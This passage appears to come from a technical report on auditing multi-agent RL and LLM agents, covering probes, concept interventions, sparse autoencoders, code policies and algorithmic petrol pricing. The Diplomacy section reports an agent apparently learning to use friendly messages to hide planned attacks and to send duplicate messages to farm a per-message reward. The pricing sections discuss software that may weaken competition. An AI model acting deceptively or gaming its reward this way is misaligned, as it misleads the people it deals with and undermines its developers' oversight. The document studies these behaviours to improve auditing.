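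Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, and the fitted values are $\mathbf{w} = (3, -1)$ and $b = -1$. For the hidden state (1, 0.5), the weighted sum in the exponent is 1.5, and the probe gives "yes" a probability of 82 per cent. For (0, 0.5), the sum is −1.5 and the probability is 18 per cent.

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about Capture the Flag and asked each one about five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. They fitted probes for the resulting 200 features on 4.5 million game situations. They scored each probe by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a random "yes" moment than to a random "no" moment (50 per cent for guessing).

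Jaderberg and colleagues used one probe to detect whether both flags were stray, meaning that players had dropped them away from their bases. It scored 91 per cent on the full agent and 70 per cent on the self-play baseline. The baseline also had hand-made rewards and a simpler network, so the gap doesn't show how much the population contributed. They ran the same probes on a randomly initialised agent because even an untrained network carries some information about what is on the screen.

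Single neurons came to represent some facts. For example, one neuron was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. To find such neurons, a program searched for the neuron and threshold that best separated "yes" from "no" over 100 games, and accepted the neuron if this rule was right more than 97 per cent of the time. The full agent had four of these neurons and the self-play agent had two. After 45,000 training games, the information was still spread over many neurons, and a single neuron represented it only at around 200,000 games.

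For rare events, the 97 per cent threshold is less strict than it looks. If a teammate held the flag 2 per cent of the time, always answering "no" would be right 98 per cent of the time. The researchers' plots of each neuron's activity in different situations are therefore better evidence than the threshold.

### Whether the agent uses what the network encodes

A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but the agent may not act on it. Suppose an agent attacks whenever the first number in its hidden state is positive, and the second number is 1 if its teammate has the flag and 0 otherwise. A probe could read the teammate's status perfectly from the second number, but changing that number would not change the agent's actions.

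A probe can find information in a network that doesn't affect the agent's actions. This could easily happen in the Capture the Flag agents, because their networks learned to estimate future reward, predict immediate rewards and control what appeared on the screen, as well as choose actions. Information about whether a teammate has the flag could improve a prediction of reward without affecting where the agent goes. A probe can also miss information that the agent uses, if the network stores it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

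To find out whether the agent acts on a fact, an auditor has to change how the network represents it. For example, an auditor could set the teammate neuron to its "has the flag" level when the teammate does not have the flag, then check whether the agent starts to escort the teammate. Jaderberg and colleagues did not alter any neurons, so their probes do not establish their conclusion that the agents' compressed representation of the game enabled their complex behaviour. Their evidence about tagging is stronger because they intervened. They discarded some of the agents' successful tags until the agents' accuracy was similar to that of humans, and the agents still won more often than humans did.

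### Policies that act through named concepts

Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, designed policies that make this kind of test much easier. One part of the network, $f$, turns the observation $o$ into estimates $\hat c$ of named facts, such as a partner's position. The other part chooses an action from these estimates alone:

$$\hat c = f(o), \qquad a \sim \pi^{\text{act}}(\cdot \mid \hat c)$$

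During training, the simulator supplies the true value of every concept. The network minimises $L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_C$, where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $L_C$ is the error in the concept estimates, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that error. Grupen and colleagues report that policies trained this way performed as well as ordinary ones. After training, the auditor can replace a concept estimate with another value and measure how much reward the team loses.

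*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) describes the experiments in full. Ten of the policies learned to make tomato soup in a shared kitchen from the Melting Pot suite, with ingredients and tools on both sides. In one pair, one agent carried tomatoes to the pot while the other fetched dishes and delivered the soup. The pair's reward collapsed when Grupen replaced all of the agents' estimates about each other. Another pair worked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen, and the same change did not reduce their reward.

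Grupen then replaced one concept at a time for the coordinating pair, and only the direction the partner was facing mattered. The replacement value might have caused the failure simply because the network had never seen it in training, so Grupen repeated the test with directions taken from real games and with unfamiliar ones. The results were consistent. When he trained new policies without this concept, the agents relied mainly on whether the partner was carrying soup.

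Given these results, a partner who does the same work but faces a different way could disrupt the whole team of cooks. Grupen suggests that such narrow conventions are one reason agents often do badly with unfamiliar partners. But an auditor can't assume that agents from the next training run will depend on the same signal.

Replacing an agent's estimates about itself shows how much that agent contributes to its team. In a two-player cooking game, replacing a cook's estimate of its own position doesn't reduce the team's performance if that cook never moves, but reduces it a lot if both cooks contribute.

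The method only works if developers train the policy this way from the start, so it can't be used to audit an ordinary network like AlphaStar's. People also choose the concepts, so a strategy that depends on something else may never develop, or the network may encode the extra information in the concept estimates. For example, its estimate of distance could be slightly too high whenever a door is open. If an altered agent switches to another strategy that earns the same reward, measuring reward alone won't reveal the change.

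### From one agent to the group

In a version of Capture the Flag from Melting Pot, tests on individual agents also showed how a team had divided its work. The red team was losing at episode 45 of training but had found a dominant strategy by episode 55. Grupen then altered each red agent's concepts. The first agent did worse without accurate information about itself, its home flag or the blue attacker, which suggested that it was defending the base. The second needed information about both flags and all the other players, which suggested that it was attacking. Watching the games confirmed both roles.

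However, a group can coordinate even if none of its members uses information about the others. In another experiment in Grupen's thesis, three pursuers had to catch an evader. In one version, the pursuers couldn't see one another and learned fixed roles, each always approaching from its own direction. An auditor who tested for coordination by blocking information about teammates would find no effect, because these pursuers had no such information to begin with, and might wrongly conclude that they were acting independently. Fixed roles also made the team fragile. It failed once the pursuers' speed fell to 80 per cent of the evader's, while pursuers that could see one another succeeded at 50 per cent.

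Grupen also measured coordination by how much each pursuer's movement influenced what its teammates did next. Pursuers that had learned to respond to one another exchanged up to 0.375 bits of information per step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other methods. But the score also rose slightly at low speeds for pursuers that chased the evader and ignored one another, an artefact Grupen calls "phantom coordination". One pursuer's move can change where the evader goes, and the others follow the evader, so we should expect some statistical link between their movements even without teamwork.

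With more agents, Grupen looks for pairs of concepts that have similar effects on every agent's reward when altered. In a small invented game, two agents each earn 1 for pulling the correct lever. If both are right, Agent 1 then chooses between two doors, one of which gives another 1. With perfect play, Agent 1 earns 2. If its choice of door becomes random, it earns 1.5 on average. If Agent 2's choice of lever becomes random, Agent 1 reaches the doors only half the time and again averages 1.5. The method links these two concepts, and Agent 1's second reward does depend on Agent 2.

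But the similarity of two effects does not measure dependence. With four doors instead of two, a random choice of door would reduce Agent 1's earnings to 1.25, while a random lever choice by Agent 2 would still reduce them to 1.5. The effects would no longer match, although Agent 1 would depend on Agent 2 exactly as before. An auditor can use these links to decide which combinations of agents to test, but still has to test the agents together.

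### Sorting recorded play

Jaderberg and colleagues sorted two-second clips of Capture the Flag play into 32 groups with a method that did not need access to the agents' networks. They described each of a clip's 30 steps with 56 yes-or-no facts, such as which room the agent was in and who had each flag. A neural network learned to compress the resulting 1,680 values to 128 numbers and reconstruct the clip from them, so similar clips tended to get similar numbers. A second program then modelled 400,000 of these compressed clips as 32 overlapping clusters and assigned each clip to one of them.

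People then examined and named the groups. One group contained "opponent base camping", the tactic of waiting in the opposing base for the flag to reappear. Nobody had told the program to look for this tactic, but people had chosen facts that could describe it. Without information about rooms, the program might have mixed these clips with other kinds of waiting. It could also miss patterns lasting much longer than two seconds. All the recordings came from games against a pair of scripted bots, so they might not include reactions that only other opponents would provoke.

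Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, developed a method called MOHBA that groups the behaviour of whole teams as well as that of individual agents. It needs only the recorded states and actions, and no information about rewards or about which policy produced each recording. For each recording $\tau$, it computes a code $z$ for the team and a code $z^i$ for each agent $i$. Averaged over recordings, training maximises

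$$\sum_{t,i} \log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t, z^i) - \beta\left[\sum_i D\big(q(z^i \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z^i \mid z)\big) + D\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\right]$$

The sum of logarithms is high when the model can predict each agent's action $a^i_t$ in state $s_t$ from that agent's code. The penalty $D$, weighted by $\beta$, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It keeps the agents' codes close to what the team's code predicts and encourages the team's codes to form clusters.

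In one test, three agents earned reward by climbing any of three equally distant hills, and all 27 ways of assigning agents to hills earned the same reward. Omidshafiei and colleagues compared two training runs that ended with similar rewards. The codes showed that the teams behaved differently, and that only one agent behaved the same way in both runs. On OpenAI's saved hide-and-seek policies, the groups closely matched labels from human experts. This is encouraging, but it only tests whether the method can find strategies that people already know about.

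Methods of this kind can't sort behaviour that the recordings don't contain. They would put all of Tran and Yu's pricing agents in one group, whether or not the agents would punish a price cut.

Recordings can be very useful when the same situation will come up again. Two professional games testers first played against the Capture the Flag agents on a single fixed map. They studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, then planned flag captures that avoided those routes. After six hours, they could win consistently. Once the map changed every game, they never found a strategy that won consistently.

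### Sparse autoencoders and a Diplomacy agent

Probes need someone to write the questions first. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for its own features in a network's activity. It turns a list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list of features $\mathbf{z}$, then tries to rebuild the original from them:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

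ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt list. The last term penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few of them. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the text that activates it most. One feature might respond to royal titles and another to apologies.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this technique to study an agent learning Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often break them. The agent was Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open language model trained with GRPO, the method that Tran and Yu used. It was a single learner, not part of an evolving population. Two training runs, only one of which improved its play, produced 6,400 game records in total.

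The autoencoder was applied to Gemma 3, a different language model from the Qwen3 agent, as it processed the agent's transcripts. An active feature therefore indicates that Gemma 3 detected something in the text, but does not reveal computations that Qwen3 never wrote down. In this respect, the method is closer to sorting recorded play than to probing the agent's network.

Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each of about 262,000 features responded to the agent's own text in 900 games from the successful run, and looked for features that became more or less active during training. A language model then described the most promising features and grouped related ones. Separately, other language models summarised the games and proposed hypotheses about what had changed.

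The feature groups showed details of style and negotiation. As training continued, the agent more often wrote as Napoleon or an emperor, switched to foreign languages, issued ultimatums and divided the map into "my area" and "your area". The summaries showed broader changes, such as more aggression towards Germany and more offers of peace just before an attack.

To check these hypotheses, the researchers had three developers of the training environment rate whether each one was helpful. They also gave language-model judges two short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and tested whether the judges could pick the later one with and without the hypothesis. Human volunteers did a similar task with 18 of the hypotheses.

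| Source of hypotheses | Average helpfulness rating | Helped model judges | Helped volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 0.63 out of 1 | 9 of 20 | not tested |
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Game summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |

The summaries got the best ratings but did worst in both tests. An auditor who relied on expert opinion alone would have kept many hypotheses that didn't help anyone identify the later passage.

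The feature groups' success in 26 out of 29 cases is also less impressive than it looks. In the main test, Yan and colleagues chose one passage because it contained the behaviour and the other at random. If the hypothesis is that references to Napoleon increase, and they chose the late passage because it mentions him, a judge can answer correctly even if such references were just as common earlier. When they chose both passages at random, features still improved accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 8 in the main test, but they don't give separate figures for the groups.

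Among volunteers, the hypothesis about dividing the map raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, and the one about imperial role-play raised it by 35. Hypotheses about foreign languages and corrupted text lowered it by 28 and 19 points respectively. Several of the foreign-language pairs contained no foreign language, so on those pairs the hypothesis could only confuse people. The study collected only about 15 answers per hypothesis, so chance could move a score by 25 points in either direction. The published changes also all use the same 48 per cent baseline, so a hypothesis could look harmful just because its passages were harder to judge.

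The hypothesis that matters most for safety was that the agent increasingly used friendly messages to hide planned attacks. It lowered the volunteers' accuracy by 23 points, but this is poor evidence that deception did not increase. Readers have to compare a promise with the orders that follow it to recognise deception, and a 250-token passage (roughly 200 words) often contains only one of them. A better test would compare the agent's promises with its moves throughout each game.

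Yan and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours could improve play. They gave an untrained Qwen3 model a prompt describing ten of them, with examples, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report that the increase is statistically significant and that they ran ten games in each condition, but their test statistic matches twenty. With ten, the result would narrowly miss significance at the usual 5 per cent level. Because the prompt combined all ten behaviours, the experiment can't show which ones helped. It also can't show whether any of them caused the trained agent's improvement.

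From the sixth training step, one feature was much more active in the successful run than in the failed one. The runs' rewards didn't separate until three steps later. The feature corresponded to using the correct tool to end a phase of the game, which the agent in the failed run never learned to do. One pair of runs can't establish that this feature would predict failure elsewhere, but the developers learned what had gone wrong and could monitor for the same problem by counting calls to that tool.

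The features also revealed a side effect of the reward. The agent earned 0.02 for each message it sent during movement phases, and it learned to send duplicates. It also started writing duplicate entries in its private diary, although diary entries earned no reward. A simple text search confirmed both behaviors. Someone who had read the reward function could have predicted the duplicate messages, but probably not the duplicate diary entries.

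## Turning policies into readable rules or code

Probes and sorted recordings each give an auditor a partial view of a policy, while a list of readable rules could in principle cover everything the policy does. An auditor can try to translate a trained network into rules, but the translation may be wrong. Developers can instead train policies that are themselves programs. This avoids translation errors because the program is the policy, though people may still misread it.

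### Extracting rules from trained networks

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tried translation on networks trained for two standard control tasks, CartPole and Acrobot, using eight networks with different seeds for each task. Each network learned alone, so the study doesn't cover reactions to co-players. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and scores a point for each step, up to 500. In Acrobot, it swings a two-part arm up to a target height and loses a point for each step until it succeeds or reaches 500 steps.

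Rules from different networks can be compared only if they use the same state labels. Before training, Liu ran a random policy and fixed four ranges for each measurement, such as the pole's angle in CartPole, so that each range contained an equal number of observations. A state's label is its combination of ranges, so CartPole, with four measurements, has $4^4 = 256$ labels and Acrobot, with six, has $4^6 = 4{,}096$. When each network had its own ranges, the same label could refer to different states.

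A program then counted each network's actions under each label during training. An action became a rule if the network had chosen it at least 8 times and in at least 70 per cent of its visits to that label. For example, if a network visited a label 20 times and pushed left on 15 of those visits, "push left" became a rule because its share was 75 per cent. With a threshold of 90 per cent, that label would have no rule.

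Liu also combined the networks' rules into a single policy, which follows the matching rule with the highest percentage. If a state's label matches no rule from any of the networks, the state is called a blind spot, and the policy falls back on the networks themselves. Blind spots are gaps in the description and don't imply that the networks act badly. In an early pilot with two networks and a threshold of 90 per cent, every state tested was a blind spot, so the policy never used a rule. In the main study, with eight networks and a threshold of 70 per cent, blind spots made up 1.7 per cent of decisions in CartPole and 4.3 per cent in Acrobot.

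The rules had few blind spots but were still a poor guide to behaviour. Two of the CartPole networks had rules for 77 of the same labels, with the same action for all 77. An auditor who compared only these rules would have thought the networks nearly interchangeable. Yet on 10,000 new states, the networks chose the same action only 51.4 per cent of the time, about as often as if each had chosen at random. In states from one network's games, the other almost always pushed in a single direction. Liu suggests that the ranges may be too coarse, so that two networks can share a rule for a label while acting differently in most of the states it covers.

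The combined rules also lasted only 206 steps on average in CartPole, while the median network lasted 359 and four of the eight networks reached 500. The rules perform so much worse than the networks they describe that they must leave out something important.

In Acrobot, much of the problem came from how Liu had recorded the actions. During training, a network samples actions from its probabilities, but Liu's tests always used the most probable action. Rules built from the training record averaged −443, worse than the −187 from picking among the matching rules at random. When Liu rebuilt the rules from each network's most probable actions, the score rose to −142. An auditor should therefore extract rules from the policy as people will run it.

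Liu also tried forcing the CartPole networks to follow their own extracted rules during training. Scores fell for five networks and rose for three. On average, the share of test states with a rule rose from 48 to 76 per cent, but the networks' agreement with the rules in those states fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The next set of rules was extracted from a record that included the forced actions, so actions forced by a rule counted as evidence for it. About 68 per cent of the observations behind the final rules came from forced actions, and no rule was dropped. The result could look like an improvement if a developer reported only the share of states with a rule.

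Liu treats auditability as six separate properties, including an intact record, coverage by rules and agreement between policies. Liu's record was intact, and a cryptographic check caught a deliberate change to one reward, but rules derived from an intact record can still be misleading.

If a readable policy extracted from a network plays well enough, it can be deployed in the network's place, and it no longer matters whether it describes the network accurately. Liu cites VIPER, an older method that extracts a policy by imitating a network, and reports that its developers formally verified properties of the extracted policies on several control tasks.

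### Best responses written as code

Searching directly for a good program is difficult because changing one symbol can break it. Training can improve a neural network gradually, since a small change to its weights usually changes its behaviour only slightly. Sadmine (2024), in a University of Alberta thesis, describes the space of programs as very large and discontinuous, and uses language models to supply starting programs for self-play.

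*Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM-PSRO, a version of PSRO in which every policy is a Python program. PSRO adds best responses to a growing population. Each round of LLM-PSRO combines the current programs into a "Mixture Bot". Before each game, the bot picks one program at random according to their equilibrium probabilities. A language model reads the Mixture Bot's full code and writes several programs to beat it, and the one that wins most often joins the population.

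Bachrach and colleagues tested the method on checkers with CodeLlama-7b, a small language model, in 20 runs that each started with three programs. After five rounds, the original three had about a quarter of the equilibrium weight. They would have kept about three eighths if the five new programs had been no better, so the new programs were stronger than the old ones. However, the researchers did not test the new programs against players from outside the population.

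Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, extended this work at Google DeepMind. Their method, CSRO, gives the language model the rules of the game, the format that the program must follow, and either the code of the current opponents or a summary of their strategies. It has three variants:

- In the zero-shot variant, the model writes one program, which joins the population without further changes.
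- In the refinement variant, a program that loses to the current mixture goes back to the model with its score, for up to ten revisions.
- The evolutionary variant uses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly alters programs. It favours high-scoring programs as starting points and keeps several separate groups so that they don't all become alike.

The language model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, so newer models might do better.

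### Results in rock-paper-scissors and poker

The first test was rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws, with one point for each win and minus one for each loss. Hennes and colleagues ran CSRO for 20 rounds, then tested the final equilibrium mixtures against 43 hand-written bots from old programming competitions. Some of these bots always play rock, while the best combine many ways of predicting the opponent.

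The table shows the average score per match, the loss to the most difficult bot, and what Hennes and colleagues call the aggregate score, which is the first minus the second. They report averages over five seeds for the trained methods.

| Method | Average score | Worst-case loss | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, evolutionary | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| CSRO, refinement with opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
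| CSRO, zero-shot with summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Language model choosing each throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |

The evolutionary variant had the lowest worst-case loss of the three CSRO variants in the table, and refinement had the highest aggregate score. Hennes and colleagues attribute the evolutionary variant's low average to PSRO's objective. Weak opponents drop out of the equilibrium mixture, so a thorough search improves play against strong opponents but gains little from learning to exploit bots that always play rock.

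The language model that chose each throw directly scored slightly higher than the refinement variant, but it needed 1,000 model calls per match. CSRO's programs need none once they are written. Language models that choose moves directly can also be easily exploited, as Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) found in *Game of Thoughts*.

Choosing every throw at random scores zero on average against every bot, and the neural baseline did much worse than that. The comparison therefore shows only that CSRO beat one poorly performing setup, and gives little evidence of what well-trained networks could do.

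Small differences in worst-case loss mean little. The evolutionary variant's figure is 25.2 ± 20.3. The main results list five seeds, but a more detailed table lists three for this variant. Picking the worst of 43 results also exaggerates losses. The language model's published results are averages over 16 matches against each bot. Over that many matches, even a player who throws at random would typically appear to lose by about 14 to one of the bots.

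Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training data probably included strategies for rock-paper-scissors. Without information about opponents, its programs still averaged 135.3, which suggests that general knowledge of the game accounts for much of the average score. However, these programs had a worst-case loss of 614.2, so information about opponents made the programs much more robust.

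The second test used 100-hand matches of Leduc poker. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and one shared card appears after the first round of betting. A pair beats any other hand, and otherwise the highest card wins. The opponents were an equilibrium player, a player who always calls, and one who folds whenever possible. The table shows averages over three seeds.

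| Method | Average winnings | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| CSRO, evolutionary | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| CSRO, refinement | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| CSRO, zero-shot | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with neural networks | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Equilibrium player | 39.8 | 0.0 |

The evolutionary variant won more on average than the equilibrium player because it learned about its opponents during a match. Against the player who always calls, it won 110.3, compared with the equilibrium player's 62.1.

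Nobody trained an exploiter against the CSRO programs, so their worst-case loss of 4.4 against three opponents is only a lower bound on their exploitability. The hardest of the three was the equilibrium player, and Timbers and colleagues found in Leduc poker that such a player can miss most of what a best response would win.

### Reading a poker program

Hennes and colleagues published the poker program with the highest average winnings. It is about 400 lines long, and an auditor can work out what it does without playing a hand.

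After each hand, the program records how the opponent acted in each situation, defined by the betting round, the shared card and the bets so far. Before acting, it estimates $e$, its chance of having the better hand, counting a tie as half, and $f$, the chance that the opponent will fold to a raise. It then chooses the action with the highest expected value.

Suppose the shared card has just appeared, the pot is 4, and the program acts first. It can call, which is free here, or raise by 4. The code gives these values:

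$$V_{\text{call}} = 4e, \qquad V_{\text{raise}} = 4f + (1-f)(12e - 4)$$

If the opponent folds, the program wins the pot of 4. If the opponent calls, the pot grows to 12, including the 4 the program just paid. If $f$ is below one half, raising is worth more when $e$ is greater than $(4-8f)/(8-12f)$.

If the program has no record of the situation, it sets $f$ to 0.33. Otherwise, it adds one to each of its counts of folds, calls and raises. The table shows the results.

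| Opponent's earlier responses in this situation | Estimated $f$ | Program raises if $e$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 0.33 | 34% |
| One fold | 0.50 | 0% |
| One fold and one call | 0.40 | 25% |
| Ten calls | 0.08 | 48% |

After an opponent folds once, the program will raise the next time the same situation arises if its hand has any chance of winning. An opponent could deliberately fold a poor hand, then wait for a strong one. The auditor would need to run simulations to learn whether this is profitable over 100 hands, but has found a specific weakness to test that ordinary games might rarely reveal.

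Another possible weakness is how the program estimates the opponent's card. If the opponent raises before the shared card appears, the program multiplies the weight of each possible jack by 0.1 and that of each king by 2, so it treats a given king as 20 times as likely as a given jack. These numbers are fixed, so the program doesn't adjust to an opponent who often raises with jacks.

The code also shows that the published description of the program is inaccurate. In the situation above, the program raises if it has at least slightly less than an even chance of winning. Hennes and colleagues say that it learns to raise only with very strong hands against a player who always calls. But it raises with a king when the shared card is a jack, a hand with no pair that has a 62.5 per cent chance of winning, counting ties as half.

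### Comments that don't match the code

The program's own comments are less reliable. The opening comment describes a strategy based on a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to how passive or aggressive the opponent is, but the code contains no such parameter. According to a later comment, one function adapts bravery at the start of each hand, but that function only records where the players are sitting. The program also counts the hands played and some of the opponent's calls, and never uses either count.

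The program keeps separate records for each situation, so a fold with a shared king doesn't change how it bets with a shared queen. An auditor who relied on the comments would wrongly expect the program to become bolder or more cautious in general.

In a short conference version of the paper, Hennes and colleagues report that they found dynamic "bravery" parameters when they inspected the generated code. They may have been describing a program other than the published one. If they meant the published program, its comments misled even the first people to read it.

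CSRO's method of improving programs could explain the mismatch. For poker, it prompts the language model to edit an existing program by replacing passages of up to four lines. An earlier version may have had a bravery parameter that later edits removed without updating the comments. CSRO keeps programs according to their scores, and an inaccurate comment doesn't lower a score. An auditor should therefore read the code with the comments removed and treat each comment as a claim to check.

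### How readable the programs are

Hennes and colleagues asked whether CSRO's policies are demonstrably easier to interpret than neural networks. Their evidence is their own reading of the best programs. Bachrach and colleagues likewise describe their checkers programs as fully readable but did not test this on readers.

A direct test would give people a program, ask them to predict its actions in situations it has not yet been run on, and then run it to check. Comparing readers who see the comments with readers who don't would show whether the comments help. The test is worth doing because opinions about explanations can be wrong, as the expert ratings in Yan and colleagues' Diplomacy study were.

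Some programs are readable line by line but still hard to predict. The rock-paper-scissors program with the highest average score combines 32 methods of predicting the opponent's next throw. Each method's prediction gets votes equal to the fifth power of the method's recent score, so doubling the score multiplies the votes by 32. An auditor who understands every method may still need to run the program to know what it will do after 600 throws.

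CSRO's result is also a mixture of programs. Twenty 400-line programs would total 8,000 lines, although Hennes and colleagues note that the equilibrium often puts most of its weight on the newest program.

Even so, code is much easier to experiment on than an ordinary network, because individual assumptions are easier to find and change. An auditor can change the 20-to-1 weighting of kings over jacks in the poker program, replay the same hands, and see which decisions change.

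### Larger games and opponents who read the code

Hennes and colleagues leave open whether CSRO can work in games such as Stratego or StarCraft, where the language model would need a short description of a complicated state and many opponents. Rock-paper-scissors and Leduc poker have only three actions each, and a few words can describe everything a player sees in either game.

Some evidence comes from richer settings. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) reports Python programs for Atari games that performed competitively with deep reinforcement learning after much less training, but these are single-agent games. *Quality-Diversity Self-Play* evolves competing populations of programs in a simulated chase between a pursuer and an evader, and *PolicyEvolve* applies population-based training to programs for multiplayer games. A program for a game like Capture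 the Flag, which agents see as raw pixels, would probably still need a neural network to recognise players and flags, and that network would be no easier to read than before.

Opponents, like auditors, can read a policy written as code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a language model reads the other agents' source code and writes a policy in response. This could help agents cooperate, because each could check how the others would react before relying on them. In a competitive game, it would let an opponent find out how the poker program responds to a single fold without playing a hand.

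## What has been observed in deployed systems

People who study a deployed system from outside usually can't read its source code or test a copy in new situations, so they have to work from what the system has already done. Among the population-trained agents described so far, AlphaStar came closest to deployment when it played on a public server. Commercial pricing programs for petrol stations and commercial agents built from language models provide more evidence about how learning agents interact. Outsiders can't tell whether population-based training shaped the pricing programs, because the developers publish little about how the programs work.

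### Petrol prices in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to petrol stations in Germany after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov, explain the work in a shorter 2023 article with the same main title.

The software's developers say that it learns from past prices, costs and sales, sets a price, and then learns from the resulting sales. They say most stations let it run without human intervention. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as one developer whose software many German stations adopted. Station prices are public in Germany, so a program can follow every price change by its rivals. If neighbouring stations both use software that keeps learning, the market resembles a multi-agent training run in which no designer chooses the co-players.

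Stations don't announce that they have bought such software, so the economists had to infer it from changes in each station's behaviour. They tracked four measures:

- how many times a day the station changed its price;
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes;
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil;
- how strongly it responded to local weather.

For each measure, a statistical test identified the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. The economists classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations qualified.

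Some of these matches could be coincidence. If a station's four weeks fell at random over three years, at least two would be that close together about a quarter of the time. But random matches would be spread evenly over the period, whereas most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when developers were starting to promote the software widely in Germany.

Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect their profits. For example, a station might buy the software because a new housing estate will soon bring it more customers, which might have raised its margin anyway. The economists therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since headquarters may help pay for the software. A brand's decision is unlikely to depend on one housing estate. The method could still mislead if the brands that promoted the software changed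 something else at the same time, such as their supply contracts.

The table shows the estimated effect on margins, the difference between a station's price and its cost.

| Stations | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Adopters on average | about +15% |
| Adopters with no local competitor | no increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, some adopt | no increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, all adopt | almost +40% |

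An earlier draft by Assad and colleagues reported an average increase of 9 per cent, and an increase of 28 per cent in two-station markets where both stations adopted. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

### What higher margins leave open

The software raised margins only at stations with a local competitor. This suggests that it weakened competition, because software that only helped stations predict demand should have raised margins at the other stations too. The results are also evidence against a simple habit of charging more, because a station with that habit would have a higher margin even if its neighbour had no software. But they don't show whether stations punish price cuts or have only learned not to make them.

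The most direct evidence about strategy comes from how stations reacted to one another. Where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Clark and Ershov describe this as somewhat like punishment or price matching.

However, speed of response was one of the four measures used to identify adopters, so faster reactions are partly built into the definition of an adopter, although the difference between cuts and rises is not. Two stations may also cut prices within minutes of each other because fuel has become cheaper for both. Even a real reaction to a rival may not be punishment, because partly matching a cut can be the most profitable short-run response, as it was in Tran and Yu's market.

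The economists couldn't inspect the programs or tell whether neighbouring stations used the same one. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software companies or petrol brands they mention. Tran and Yu suggest forcing price cuts in real markets. Doing this at some stations would be more informative, but the owners would have to agree.

### A regulator gets the source code

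*Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) describes Aprix, a program that recommends daily prices to petrol stations in Brazil. It combines competitors' public prices with each client's costs and sales, and the station's manager decides whether to accept the recommendation. The software company behind Aprix described its preferred strategy in its advertising. One brochure used the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain price wars, and the company's webinars urged clients not to chase sales with discounts. This is almost the opposite of an emergent strategy, since an auditor could have learned from the brochure what to test for.

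Economists at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, compared weekly prices at Aprix's client stations with those at other stations in the same municipality from January 2015 to May 2022. They didn't know when each client had started using Aprix, so they used early 2020 for all of them, because the company's client base had reportedly grown by 500 per cent that year. Relative to the other stations, clients' petrol prices rose by about 0.5 to 0.8 per cent and their ethanol prices by 0.7 to 1.1 per cent. The economists called the effect low and warned that other factors might have caused it.

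These figures are much smaller than the German ones, which measure margins rather than prices. If a station's margin were 6 per cent of the pump price and its costs stayed the same, a price rise of 0.5 to 0.8 per cent would increase the margin by 8 to 13 per cent.

The comparison might also underestimate the effect, because clients compete with the stations in the comparison group. If the software led clients to charge three centavos more per litre and their neighbours responded by charging two more, the comparison would show an increase of only one centavo. The German study largely avoids this problem when it compares markets where every station adopted the software with markets where none did.

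CADE (2026) announced a settlement with Aprix's developer in April 2026, without a ruling on whether anyone had colluded. For two years, the company must keep its clients' data separate, leave them free to reject its recommendations, and notify CADE when its clients reach a 20 per cent share of a municipal market. It also gave CADE the source code and access for audits.

The 20 per cent threshold should give CADE an early warning if Brazilian stations behave like German ones, whose margins rose in small markets only when every station had adopted pricing software. In a town with three stations of equal size, a single client would exceed the threshold. But none of the obligations Oliveira Neto lists requires the company to test what happens when several stations in a town follow its recommendations. CADE could run this test itself with the source code, but if the program learns from data,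 CADE would also need the learned parameters and realistic data for each station.

### Strategies that competition law may miss

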